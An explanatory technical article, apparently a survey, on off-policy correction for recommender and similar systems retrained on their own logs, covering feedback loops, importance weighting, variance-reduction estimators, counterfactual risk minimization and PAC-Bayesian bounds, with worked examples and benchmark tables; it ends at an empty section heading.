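# Off-policy correction when a deployed model is retrained on its own logs

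## How does a deployed model come to train on its own choices?

Off-policy correction is a set of statistical methods for estimating how one decision rule would perform from records that a different rule produced. Companies need these methods when they repeatedly replace a deployed model with one trained on its predecessor's records. Recommender systems, which pick songs, videos or products for each user, are the standard case. Advertising systems work the same way, and developers train some language models on the models' own well-rated outputs. In each case, the deployed model determines which records its successor trains on, and without correction the successor can repeat whatever its predecessor happened to show most. The most common correction, importance weighting, gives a record more weight the less likely the old model was to make the recorded choice.

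### The retraining cycle

*ReLoop* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes this cycle in industrial recommenders. The system shows items to users and records which ones they click. Clicked items become positive training examples, and items the user passed over become negative ones. Engineers train a ranking model on a sliding window of these examples and deploy it to score the candidates for each request and display them in order of score. The servers log the new displays and clicks, and the next round of training uses the updated log. An item that the system never displayed produces no training example.

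A deployed model can be retrained on the results of its own choices within an hour. *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a music recommender at Yandex, the Russian internet company, that receives new weights every 10 minutes. The median delay between a listener's action and the arrival of a model trained on it is 45 minutes. Past recommendations enter Sona's training at more than one point. One training objective is to reproduce only the displayed tracks that the listener then engaged with. The short codes that identify tracks are also based partly on 220 to 240 million pairs of tracks that the production recommender had put in the same response. The engineers discard traffic from probe and evaluation models because it would create a feedback loop with the training data, but they keep the deployed model's own traffic.

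Other services have built the same loop. *IntHQ* (2026) reports that the mapping app Amap returns the model's responses and users' feedback to the store that engineers use to assemble the next training round. *TAGR* (2026) describes continual training on request logs in the live-stream advertising system of the video platform Kuaishou, which serves more than 400 million people a day.

### Policies, versions and logs

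The theory describes such a system with five terms. A *context* is the information the system has when it chooses, such as the listener's history, the device and the time of day for a music service. An *action* is the choice it makes, which here is the track it plays. The *reward* is a number from 0 to 1 that scores the listener's response, for example 1 if the listener finishes the track and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each context, written π(a | x) for action a in context x. A model that always plays the top-scoring track is also a policy, because it gives that track probability 1 and every other track 0. The *value* of a policy is the average reward it would earn in deployment.

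Retraining produces a sequence of policies, or *versions*, written π_0, π_1, π_2 and so on. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) describes a sequence in which π_0 acts and leaves a log that trains π_1, which then acts and leaves the log that trains π_2. In that description, the training data may also include any mixture of older records. In the formal setting of *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2025), each new version may train on a *pooled log* of everything that all earlier versions recorded.

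The *logging policy* is the policy that chose the actions in a log. A record's *propensity* is the probability that the logging policy chooses the recorded action in the recorded context. If π_0 plays a certain track to a certain kind of listener one time in ten, the record of such a play has propensity 0.1.

Each record holds a context, one action and one reward. Researchers call such data *logged bandit feedback*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler who pulls one lever learns what that lever pays and nothing about the others. Collecting more records of the same kind does not supply the missing rewards. A particular listener's Monday morning happens once and the system plays one track, so there is never a reward for a different track on that occasion. Ordinary supervised learning does not have this problem. If a photograph is labelled "dog", then "dog" is right and every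 other answer is wrong, whichever answer the model gave.

The missing rewards also follow a pattern, because the logging policy determined which rewards the system collected. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) give lending as an example in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. A lender observes repayment only among people who received a loan, so if the model turns down a whole class of good borrowers, the lender never collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Randomness in the logging policy helps because it creates comparable groups. When a service plays track A to some listeners and track B to comparable others, the average reward in one group can be used to estimate what the other group would have given if it had heard the same track.

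### Two items and no correction

Suppose a service has two items and a single context. Item A succeeds 50% of the time and item B 60%. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first version, π_0, shows A 90% of the time and B 10%. Its value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51, compared with 0.60 for a policy that always shows B.

A simple way to train π_1 is to fit it to the logged actions, weighting each example by its reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this amounts to throwing the failures away and imitating the rest. In a log of 1,000 interactions, π_0 shows A about 900 times and B about 100 times, for 450 and 60 successes. B accounts for 60 of the 510 successes, so π_1 shows B 11.8% of the time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, who worked on YouTube's recommender, give the general formula:

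π_(k+1)(a) = r(a) π_k(a) / Σ_b r(b) π_k(b)

Here r(a) is the average reward of action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The new probability is proportional to reward times old probability. B gains a little from its higher success rate, but A's nine-to-one advantage in displays outweighs it. This rule has been used in practice. Chen and colleagues tested their correction against a production model that weighted its examples by reward alone.

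The log shows B's advantage, since 60 successes in 100 displays is a higher rate than 450 in 900. The problem is that the rule compares counts of successes instead of rates. Importance weighting essentially corrects this by dividing out how often each item appeared.

Each retraining multiplies the ratio of B's share to A's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The ratio starts at 1/9, so after k retrainings it is 1.2^k / 9. B's share first exceeds A's after the thirteenth retraining.

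| Version | Share of displays going to B | Value |
|---|---|---|
| π_0 | 10.0% | 0.510 |
| π_1 | 11.8% | 0.512 |
| π_5 | 21.7% | 0.522 |
| π_10 | 40.8% | 0.541 |
| π_12 | 49.8% | 0.550 |
| π_13 | 54.3% | 0.554 |
| π_25 | 91.4% | 0.591 |

How long B takes to overtake A depends heavily on B's starting share of displays and its margin over A in success rate. If B started at 1% of displays, it would overtake A at the twenty-sixth retraining. If it started at 10% but succeeded 51% of the time instead of 60%, it would need 111 retrainings. For a service that retrains monthly, even thirteen retrainings take more than a year.

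The loop moves in the right direction, though slowly. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, derived the same update for a reinforcement-learning method. They proved that, with positive rewards and exact updates, no round lowers the policy's value and the sequence converges to the optimum. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the update as it appears when developers fine-tune a language model on its own successful answers, and explains why it can be so slow. For a single choice like the one between A and B, the relative gain from one round equals the variance of the success rates across the actions the current policy takes, divided by the square of their mean. In the two-item example, this gain is 0.35%, the step from 0.510 to 0.512. The gain shrinks when all actions succeed at similar rates, and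 also when the policy nearly always takes the same action. In Russo's example, a policy splits its choices evenly between actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round closes 1% of the gap to the best policy.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, bound how long the process can take. By their bound, the two-item service comes within 0.01 of the best achievable value after 38 retrainings; direct calculation gives 25. They also state that the rule converges to the best action among those to which the first version gives some probability. An action that starts at zero probability stays there, because the formula multiplies by the old probability every time.

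### What small logs do

That condition can fail even when B starts at 10%, because exact updates assume unlimited data, and with finite logs an item's probability can fall to zero by chance. Suppose each version trains only on the 20 interactions its predecessor logged. On average π_0 shows B twice, but the chance that it never shows B is 0.9^20, about 12%. If that happens, π_1 and every later version give B probability zero.

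B can be lost even if it appears in the log, because only successes count. The chance that 20 interactions include no success for B is 0.94^20, or 29%. In another 37% of cases, B has exactly one success, so the next version displays it only about a tenth of the time, and it runs nearly the same risk again. By the second retraining, the chance that B, the better item, has been permanently lost is above 40%.

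Real services log far more than twenty interactions, but they also choose among millions of items. An item's chance of being missing from the log depends on how many times it is expected to appear. An item that the policy shows once in a million displays is expected to appear twice in a log of two million, and its chance of not appearing at all is about 13%, close to B's.

Population genetics uses the same arithmetic. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that fitting each generation of a model to a finite sample from the last coincides with the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of neutral evolution, in which chance alone can eliminate a variant. In the two-item service, B often disappears even though it has an advantage in every round. Russo similarly worries that progress from repeated training on successes could stall if the policy collapses, because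 nothing in the method forces exploration.

The recommender that Cai and colleagues describe trains on failures as well as successes, unlike one that follows the reward-weighted rule. It predicts a click rate for each item and ranks items by that prediction. Given a large log of both items, it would estimate rates close to 50% for A and 60% for B, and would switch to B at once. With a small log, its estimates can be badly wrong. If π_0 shows B twice and gets no clicks, the estimate for B is zero. A system that always displays its top-scoring item will then stop showing B and collect no more data that could correct the estimate.

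### Four senses of drift

People who worry that such a loop will "drift" may mean any of four changes. From here on, we consider separately whether reweighting the log prevents each one.

A later version may favour an item because earlier versions showed it. Item A leads B for twelve retrainings only because of its head start. Chen and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" phenomenon. In Pagan and colleagues' classification, it is an "ML model feedback loop", in which a system's decisions determine which examples enter its training data.

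The system may also come to show a narrower range of items. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, imagine one viewer who likes drama and horror and another who likes drama and science fiction. By chance the system recommends drama to both, both rate it highly, and it keeps recommending drama, so the data never includes either viewer's other taste. Narrowing can also happen without such an accident, when the rule works as intended. With exact updates, the two-item service ends up always showing B and never A, although A succeeds half the time. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that retraining a generative model on the outputs that users pick moves it towards the highest reward while the variance of the reward collapses. According to *Curated Synthetic Data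 Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), starting with a broad range does not prevent narrowing if the selection always favours a single objective.

Users' responses may change as well. In the two-item service, the 50% and the 60% would themselves move, perhaps because people who hear A every day come to like it or tire of it. Pagan and colleagues give the example of a news recommender whose article selection shifts its readers' opinions. They distinguish this from a change in the measurements alone, which can occur because the time someone spends on a kind of content depends on what the system offers, even if the person's interests stay the same. The user population can change too. Speech-recognition products work less well for non-native speakers, and if some of them stop using the products, the log then represents only the users who remain.

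Finally, successive versions may depart from what the designers want, because the reward measures something else. Yandex's engineers write in *Sona Technical Report* that familiar tracks reliably keep people listening, while discovering new favourites brings benefits only over a longer period. A reward based on today's listening time would therefore favour familiar tracks. Russo gives an artificial example with a hundred actions. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5 but often score near 0 or near 1, and one reliably scores around 0.9. Training imitates only actions whose outcomes clear a threshold. A moderately high threshold speeds up improvement, because the reliable action clears it far more often than the rest. If the threshold is too high, the erratic actions clear it more often than the reliable one, and the new policy's true average falls below that of the policy it replaced.

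## How does importance weighting correct a log for the model that produced it?

In the two-item service, importance weighting corrects for π_0 showing item A more often than item B. It divides each success by the probability that π_0 gave to the displayed item, so a success for B, which π_0 showed with probability 0.1, counts 10 times, and a success for A, which it showed with probability 0.9, counts about 1.11 times.

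### The estimator and its proof

To estimate what a new policy π would earn, an engineer multiplies each logged reward by its importance weight and takes the average:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i r_i, where w_i = π(a_i | x_i) / π_0(a_i | x_i)

This is inverse propensity scoring (IPS). Under three assumptions, it is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all the logs π_0 might have produced equals the true value of π.

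Consider one record in context x. Let r(x, a) be the average reward of action a in that context, and let p(a | x) be the propensity that the servers wrote down. The expected value of weight times reward is

Σ_a π_0(a | x) × [π(a | x) / p(a | x)] × r(x, a)

The first factor, π_0(a | x), is there because π_0 chose the action. Writing the last factor as r(x, a) assumes that *rewards depend only on the context and the action*, so that a track succeeds as often when π plays it as it did when π_0 played it. If the *recorded propensities are correct*, p equals π_0 and the two cancel, leaving the sum of π(a | x) r(x, a) over the actions π_0 could have chosen. *Overlap* means that π never chooses any others, so this sum is the average reward π would earn in context x. Averaging over contexts gives V(π), as long as π will meet the same mix of contexts that π_0 met.

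The estimate can be wrong if any of the proof's assumptions fails. If π_0 never shows an item, the estimate leaves out whatever that item would earn. If the servers record a propensity of 0.05 for an item that π_0 shows 10% of the time, each of its successes counts twice as much as it should. If listeners tire of B when they hear it often, its logged success rate no longer predicts what a policy that always plays B would earn.

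### What 1,000 records can settle

The log from the two-item example has 900 displays of A with 450 successes, and 100 displays of B with 60 successes. The IPS estimate is 450 × 1.11 / 1,000 = 0.5 for the policy that always shows A, and 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.6 for the policy that always shows B. IPS recovers both success rates, so a learner that chose the policy with the higher estimate would switch to B at the first retraining, whereas the reward-weighted rule needed thirteen retrainings just to put B ahead.

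These estimates are too noisy to trust, though. The estimate for B rests on 60 successes that each count 10 times, so a few more or fewer would change it considerably. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 0.075, compared with 0.017 for A. The standard error of the difference is 0.08, so B's estimated advantage of 0.10 is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, and chance would put A ahead in about one log in nine.

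Smaller propensities make this worse. If π_0 had shown B 1% of the time, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.25. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, stress that the variance of IPS has no upper limit, because a propensity can be arbitrarily close to zero, and that it differs greatly between policies. A policy that resembles π_0 has weights near 1 and a precise estimate, and the estimates are least precise for the policies that differ most from π_0. Raising B's share from 10% to 20%, for example, gives an estimate with a standard error of only 0.018.

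### Three ways to lower the variance

The simplest remedy is *clipping*, which caps the weights at a chosen number M:

V̂_M(π) = (1/n) Σ_i r_i min(M, w_i)

Clipping the weights at M = 5 halves the standard error for always showing B, but it also lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.3, so A now looks better. More data would not correct this. When rewards are never negative, clipping can only lower an estimate, and it lowers estimates most for policies that promote rarely shown items.

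A second form of clipping puts a floor τ under the propensities and uses π(a | x) / max(π_0(a | x), τ) as the weight. With τ = 0.2, it also values always showing B at 0.3. But the two forms lead to different policies when the learner can mix the items. With weights capped at 5, B's rewards count in full until its share reaches five times the old one, so the learner stops at 50%. The next log then has propensities of 0.5, so no weight exceeds 2 and the following version shows only B. With the floor, each unit of probability adds 0.3 to the estimated value if placed on B and 0.5 if placed on A, whatever the mixture. The learner therefore shows only A, and later versions collect no data on B. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) derives the general result that, with a floor and unlimited data, the learner picks the action with the highest r(x, a) × π_0(a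 | x) / max(π_0(a | x), τ). Clipping can therefore bring back the first kind of drift, in which a version favours an item because earlier versions showed it.

*Self-normalisation* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

V̂_SN(π) = Σ_i w_i r_i / Σ_i w_i

The weights average 1 over many logs, but in any single log they average somewhat more or less. Dividing by their sum removes that source of error. For a policy that always shows B, the estimate is then B's success rate when it was shown, 60/100. The standard error of the difference between the items drops from 0.08 to 0.05, and the chance of ranking them wrongly drops from about 11% to under 3%. The division introduces a small bias in finite logs, but Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, prove that the estimate still converges to the true value as the log grows.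 It also makes training harder, because learning in small batches requires a separate term for each record, and a ratio of sums does not split that way.

*Doubly robust* estimation adds a model r̂(x, a) that predicts the reward of every action, including those π_0 did not take:

V̂_DR(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [ Σ_a π(a | x_i) r̂(x_i, a) + w_i (r_i − r̂(x_i, a_i)) ]

The inner sum is the reward model's estimate for π, and the last term uses the log to correct that model's errors. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the propensities or the reward model is right. Even a crude reward model can help. If r̂ is 0.5 for both items, the model's estimate for always showing B is 0.5, the correction adds 0.1, and the standard error is 0.050 instead of 0.075. However, someone has to build the reward model, and a poor one can raise the variance.

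| Estimator | Estimate for always showing B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| Clipped, M = 5 | 0.30 | 0.038 |
| Self-normalised | 0.60 | 0.049 |
| Doubly robust, r̂ = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.050 |

The last two are closely related. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) treats both as *baseline corrections* and derives the baseline that gives the lowest variance. In the simplest version, the engineer subtracts a constant β from every reward, applies the weights, and adds β back. The best β is the covariance of the weighted rewards with the weights, divided by the variance of the weights. For the policy that always shows B, the best β is 0.6, which gives a standard error of 0.049, the same as with self-normalisation.

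### Propensity overfitting

With plain IPS, subtracting a constant from every reward without adding it back can change which policy has the highest estimate, even though it does not change which policy is best. Suppose π_0 shows B only 80 times in 1,000, and both items succeed at their usual rates. A shortfall this large occurs by chance in about one log in fifty. B has 48 successes and A has 460, so IPS estimates the value of always showing B at 0.48 and of always showing A at 0.51, and A leads. Subtracting 1 from every reward scores a success as 0 and a failure as −1. B has 32 failures and A has 460, so the estimates become −0.32 for B and −0.51 for A, and B leads.

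The ranking flips because adding a constant c to every reward changes the IPS estimate by c times the average weight. In this log the average weight is 0.8 for always showing B and 1.02 for always showing A, so the same constant shifts the two estimates by different amounts. With self-normalised estimates, B is ahead by 0.1 under either scoring.

A learner that searches a large set of policies can find ones whose average weight is far from 1, and Swaminathan and Joachims call the resulting error *propensity overfitting*. Their example, rescaled to rewards between 0 and 1, has equal numbers of listener types and tracks, say 100 of each. Each listener type has one right track, which earns 1, and every other track earns 0.5. The logging policy picks tracks uniformly at random. If no listener type appears twice in the log, some policy repeats the logged track for every listener in it. Each record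 then has a weight of 100, and the IPS estimate for this policy is at least 50, although no policy can earn more than 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward causes the opposite failure. A policy that avoids every logged track then has zero weight on every record, so its estimate is 0, which ties with the best policy.

The learner comes to favor logged actions when rewards are positive and to avoid them when rewards are negative, regardless of how good those actions were. The first error matters most for retraining because it is a form of imitation, caused by the weights that engineers introduced to prevent it.

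### Counterfactual risk minimization

Even without such extremes, choosing the policy with the highest estimate is risky, because that estimate is often too high by chance. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Faury, Tanielian and colleagues, 2019) connects this to the "optimizer's curse" of decision theory, in which the option that looks best tends to turn out worse than estimated. In a large log, the estimate for a single policy fixed in advance is too high about half the time, while the highest of many estimates is too high more often.

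Swaminathan and Joachims proposed counterfactual risk minimization (CRM), which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. In terms of rewards, the learner chooses the policy that maximises

V̂_M(π) − λ √(Var(π) / n)

Var(π) is the sample variance of the clipped, weighted rewards, and λ sets how cautious the learner is. Setting λ to zero gives back clipped IPS. The form of the penalty comes from a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − γ, every policy in the chosen set satisfies

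V(π) ≥ V̂_M(π) − √(18 Var(π) Q / n) − 15 M Q / (n − 1)

where Q grows with the logarithm of the size of the policy set, measured by how many distinguishably different policies it contains. The guarantee needs no term for clipping bias, because clipping only lowers the estimate when rewards are non-negative. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore rescale all feedback before training so that it has the right sign.

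In the two-item log, unclipped IPS always pushes B's share to 100%, because the estimate rises steadily with that share. CRM does the same with λ = 1. With λ = 2, the penalty outweighs the gain once B's share reaches about 25%, so the next version shows B about that often. This is more than double the reward-weighted rule's 11.8%, and it also doubles the data on B for the following round. With ten times as many records, the same λ would allow a complete switch to B.

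Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models (POEM) applies CRM to policies that give each action a probability proportional to exp(w · φ(x, a)), where φ(x, a) is a list of features of the context and action, and w is the list of numbers to learn. The square root in CRM's penalty depends on all the records at once, so at the start of each pass through the data, POEM replaces it with an upper bound that is a sum over records, which allows training on small batches.

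Swaminathan and Joachims tested POEM on four standard datasets in which each item can carry several labels. The datasets contain the correct labels, so they could simulate a log and still know the true value of any policy. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the labelled data, had it sample label sets for all the training items four times, and recorded how many labels were correct but not which ones. They then trained policies on these logs with clipped IPS and with POEM. For comparison, they trained a similar model on the full labels. They ran the whole procedure ten times and reported the average number of wrong labels per item. The table shows this as the percentage of labels that are right, with results for the versions of IPS and POEM that process the full log at each step.

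| Policy | Scene (6 labels) | Yeast (14) | TMC (22) | LYRL (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 74.3 | 60.4 | 84.3 | 63.4 |
| Clipped IPS | 80.1 | 66.9 | 87.2 | 77.0 |
| POEM | 80.5 | 68.0 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| Trained on full labels | 89.0 | 79.8 | 94.6 | 94.5 |

POEM beat IPS by a statistically significant margin on every dataset, but the gain was tiny on LYRL and Scene. On TMC, it cut the average number of wrong labels from 2.81 to 2.20. Most of the improvement over the logging policy came from the importance weights themselves, and POEM still did much worse than full-label training.

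Two further experiments varied the logging policy. In the first, it was trained on anything from 1% to 100% of the data, and POEM always found a policy at least as good. The second multiplied the logging policy's scores by larger and larger constants, which made it less random and so closer to a service that always displays its top-scoring item. POEM kept improving on the logging policy while some randomness remained, usually by more when there was more randomness. Once the multiplier reached 16, POEM only matched what the logging policy would achieve by always choosing its top prediction.

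The variance penalty does not eliminate propensity overfitting. Swaminathan and Joachims found that the average weights of the policies POEM learned ranged from 1.2 to 5.4 across the four datasets, when they should have been near 1. With the rewards shifted to be negative, the averages fell to between 0 and 0.3, and on TMC the learned policy got only 21% of labels right, worse than random guessing. Norm-POEM, which puts the self-normalised estimate into the CRM objective, kept the average weight between 0.82 and 0.98 with either set of rewards. In ten new runs, it raised the share of correct labels from 67.7% to 72.3% on Yeast and from 77.2% to 80.0% on LYRL, with smaller gains on the other two datasets. The variance penalty was still useful, since without it the self-normalised learner did worse than the logging policy on TMC.

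### The Criteo test-bed

Simulated logs have exact propensities and a few thousand to a hundred thousand records. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released a much larger log with *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, covering 103 million displays of banner ads by the advertising company Criteo. Each banner holds one to six products. The logging policy drew the products at random, favouring those with higher scores, and the servers recorded the probability of the whole banner. Criteo kept this policy fixed while it collected the data.

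Before training anything, Lefortier and colleagues tested the weights, which should average close to 1 for any new policy. For a policy that fills banners uniformly at random, the average was 0.98 with one-product banners but 0.37 with five-product banners, with a 99% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.49 that excludes 1. The number of possible banners grows so fast with the number of products that the average inverse propensity rises from 12 for one product to 3.5 billion for six. The rare banners that should carry the largest weights are mostly missing from the log, so the average comes out too low and the calculated interval is too narrow. Self-normalisation made the click estimate worse. Dividing by 0.37 raised the estimate for random selection from 59 to 157 clicks per 10,000 displays, which is hard to believe because the logging policy got only 126.

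They therefore compared learning methods only on the 21 million one-product banners, using a third of the records for training, a third for choosing settings and a third for the final estimates.

| Policy | Estimated clicks per 10,000 displays, with 99% interval |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.7 ± 2.1 |
| Logging policy | 53.5 ± 0.2 |
| Regression | 48.4 ± 3.3 |
| IPS | 54.1 ± 2.5 |
| Doubly robust | 57.4 ± 14.0 |
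| POEM | 58.0 ± 3.4 |

The regression method, which is the ordinary supervised approach, predicts clicks for each product and ranks products by the prediction. It did worse than the policy that produced the log. POEM's estimate was about 8% above the logging policy's, and POEM was the only learned policy whose interval lay entirely above the logging policy's. The doubly robust policy's estimate was nearly as high, but its interval is too wide to support any conclusion. Lefortier and colleagues tuned the methods only lightly. All the figures are also importance-weighted (IPS) estimates from held-out records of the same log, and the learned policies were never tested on Criteo's users.

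### Refinements up to 2026

Later work has changed the penalty, the weights and the learning objective. Faury and colleagues showed that POEM's variance penalty is equivalent to planning for the worst case among datasets within a set statistical distance of the observed log. They replaced that distance with KL divergence, which gives extra weight to the records with the worst outcomes, and reported better results than earlier methods on four benchmarks.

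Other researchers replaced the hard cap with smoother functions. One of Aouali's estimators divides by the propensity raised to a power α between 0 and 1, while logarithmic smoothing (covered in the next section) gradually shrinks large weighted rewards. Smoothing makes training easier but can leave the bias that clipping causes. With unlimited data, a learner using the power α picks the action with the highest r(x, a) × π_0(a | x)^(1−α). In the two-item service, this action is B only if α is above about 0.92. Another family of methods groups similar actions and computes one weight per group, which keeps the weights small but cannot identify the best action within a group.

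Aouali argues that with very many actions, the main obstacle is optimisation rather than the precision of the estimate. Gradient-based training on an IPS-type objective can stall for more steps as the number of actions grows, and the objective can have exponentially many local peaks. He proposes instead maximising a weighted average of log π(a_i | x_i), which has no inferior local peaks for a common class of policies. On three recommendation datasets with 60,000, 200,000 and 1 million items, objectives of this kind produced better policies than the IPS-based ones and were much less sensitive to training settings.

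The effect of a retraining loop still depends on the choice of weights. If each record's weight is its reward, the solution is proportional to r(x, a) π_0(a | x), which is the reward-weighted rule again. If the weight is the reward divided by the propensity, the solution is proportional to the reward alone. With this second weighting, the two-item service would show B 54.5% of the time after one retraining and after every later one. What earlier versions showed would no longer affect the result, and the service would keep showing both items, but the value would stay at about 0.555 instead of reaching 0.60.

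*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) deals with services that always show the same ranked list in a given context. Its estimator builds weights from the probability that a user clicks an item, so it relies on variation in users' behaviour because the policy itself has none. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) examines which logging policy would make a later IPS estimate most accurate. It shows that in some settings the best logging policy yields more reward than the policy being evaluated and also gives a more precise estimate of that policy's value than deploying it would. In the two-item service, for example, the best log for evaluating an even split between A and B shows B 52.3% of the time, because B's larger average reward contributes more to the variance.

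For logs pooled from several policies, *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives weights that minimise the estimate's variance while keeping it unbiased. The calculation requires no reward model, only a table of averages with one row and one column for each logging policy. Adding a reward model gives a doubly robust version. If the model converges to the true rewards, this version's variance in large samples matches that of the most efficient known estimator.

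## What do PAC-Bayesian bounds guarantee for a policy learned from one log?

A PAC-Bayesian bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a lower limit on a learned policy's true value that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It applies to whichever policy the learner picks after seeing the log. With a tight enough bound, engineers could establish before deployment that a new version is better than the one it replaces. The first bound for logged bandit feedback, from 2018, was too loose for this, but later bounds have been tight enough on benchmark data.

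### Why the winner's estimate is too high

Suppose a service has 100 tracks that all succeed 50% of the time, and its logging policy picks among them uniformly at random. In a log of 10,000 records, each track appears about 100 times, and the IPS estimate for always playing one track has a standard error of 0.07. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the 100 will typically be about 0.68, even though a learner that switches to that track gains nothing.

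An ordinary 95% lower limit on each estimate does not solve the problem. Each limit fails in one log out of twenty, so an average log has about five wrong limits among the 100. The wrong limits belong to the tracks with the most inflated estimates, which the learner tends to pick. The standard remedy is to give each limit a failure probability of 0.05/100, so that all 100 hold together in at least 95% of logs. In the bounds below, a failure probability δ enters as ln(1/δ), so covering all 100 policies raises this term only from 3.0 to 7.6.

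A policy that depends on features of the context comes from an infinite set, so δ cannot be divided equally among the set's policies. The guarantee behind CRM's variance penalty uses a measure of the set's size instead. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*, object that this measure cannot be computed even for simple sets of policies, so engineers must replace it with a constant tuned on held-out records. The tuned objective no longer carries the guarantee. The tuning also relies on the same noisy estimates that the penalty was meant to guard against.

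PAC-Bayesian bounds can divide δ, the allowed failure probability, unevenly among candidate policies. Before seeing the log, the analyst fixes a reference distribution P over the candidates. The bound for a candidate with reference probability p includes an extra ln(1/p), so candidates that P favours have a smaller term. If P is uniform over 100 candidates, the extra term is ln 100 = 4.6. With δ = 0.05, adding ln(1/δ) = 3.0 gives 7.6, the same total as a union bound. If the learner ends up with a distribution Q over candidates, the extra term is the KL divergence KL(Q‖P). The bound holds for every Q at once, so the learner can search over all of them and can even choose Q by maximising the bound.

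### A policy as a distribution over decision rules

For policies, the candidates are *decision rules*, which each assign one action to every context. In *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, London and Sandler (2018) treat a randomised policy as a distribution over such rules. To choose an action, the system draws a rule from this distribution and applies it to the context, so π(a | x) is the probability that the drawn rule picks action a in context x.

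The exponential policies that POEM learns are distributions over decision rules. Adding independent random noise of a particular kind to each action's score and then taking the top-scoring action reproduces the policy's probabilities exactly, and each draw of the noise defines one rule. Sakhi and colleagues prove that every policy is a distribution over decision rules.

The two-item service has a single context, so there are only two rules, "always A" and "always B". Its first version, π_0, draws them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With π_0 as the reference, the KL divergence is 0.11 for always showing A, 0.51 for an even split and 2.30 for always showing B.

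The logging policy π_0 is a natural reference. The reference must not depend on the log, and π_0 existed before the log did. London and Sandler point out that the theory allows the reference to generate the data. A deployed version is also usually a better starting point than random choice, so good policies are more likely to lie near it, where the KL term is small. Any other distribution fixed in advance would still give a valid bound.

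This approach restricts the choice of estimator, because a policy's estimate has to equal the average of the estimates for its rules. Plain IPS and clipping with a floor on the propensities meet this condition, but capping the ratio π/π_0 or self-normalising does not. The early PAC-Bayesian work therefore used the floor, which is the form of clipping that can lock the two-item service into showing only A.

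### The first bound and the method it inspired

London and Sandler assume that one fixed logging policy gives every action some probability in every context, and that the records are independent. Restated for rewards, their bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies

V(π) ≥ V̂_τ(π) − √(2 (1/τ − V̂_τ(π)) C / (τ(n − 1))) − 2C / (τ(n − 1)), where C = KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)

Here V̂_τ is the IPS estimate with floor τ. The analyst can calculate every term, which was an advance on CRM's guarantee, but the bound is loose. The two-item log of 1,000 records shows this with δ = 0.05 and a floor of 0.1, which leaves every propensity unchanged. The estimate for always showing B is 0.6 and the terms subtracted from it total 1.76, so the bound is negative and uninformative. With 100,000 records the bound rises to 0.42, which is still below π_0's value of 0.51.

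London and Sandler derived a training objective from the bound instead of using the bound directly. For exponential policies whose weights follow a normal distribution, the bound's KL term grows with the squared distance ‖μ − μ_0‖², where μ is the average of the learned weights and μ_0 holds the logging policy's weights. They therefore trained policies to maximise the clipped IPS estimate minus a multiple of that distance. This penalty pulls the learned policy towards the logging policy, whereas the usual penalty in machine learning, the squared distance from zero, pulls it towards choosing at random.

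They tested this on Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in 10 categories) and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories). A logging policy trained on 1,000 labelled images guessed a label for each remaining image, and the log recorded only whether the guess was right. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses on new images, averaged over ten runs.

| Policy | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
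| Logging policy | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| IPS, penalty on distance from zero | 77.8 | 34.8 |
| POEM | 80.6 | 33.4 |
| IPS, penalty on distance from π_0 | 79.6 | 55.5 |
| Weighted log-probability, penalty on distance from π_0 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the two new methods and POEM did about equally well. On CIFAR-100, POEM and ordinary penalised IPS produced policies worse than the logging policy π_0, even though both methods correct for propensities. The methods that stayed near π_0 improved on it by 18 and 24 percentage points. The method in the last row replaces π(a | x) in the objective with its logarithm, as Aouali later recommended for large action sets.

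London and Sandler's method lost its advantage over the ordinary penalty as they made the logging policy more random, and it did worse than the ordinary penalty when the logging policy was worse than random choice. They also tuned the penalty strength by cross-validation, so the learned policies had no guarantee.

### From a penalty to a guarantee

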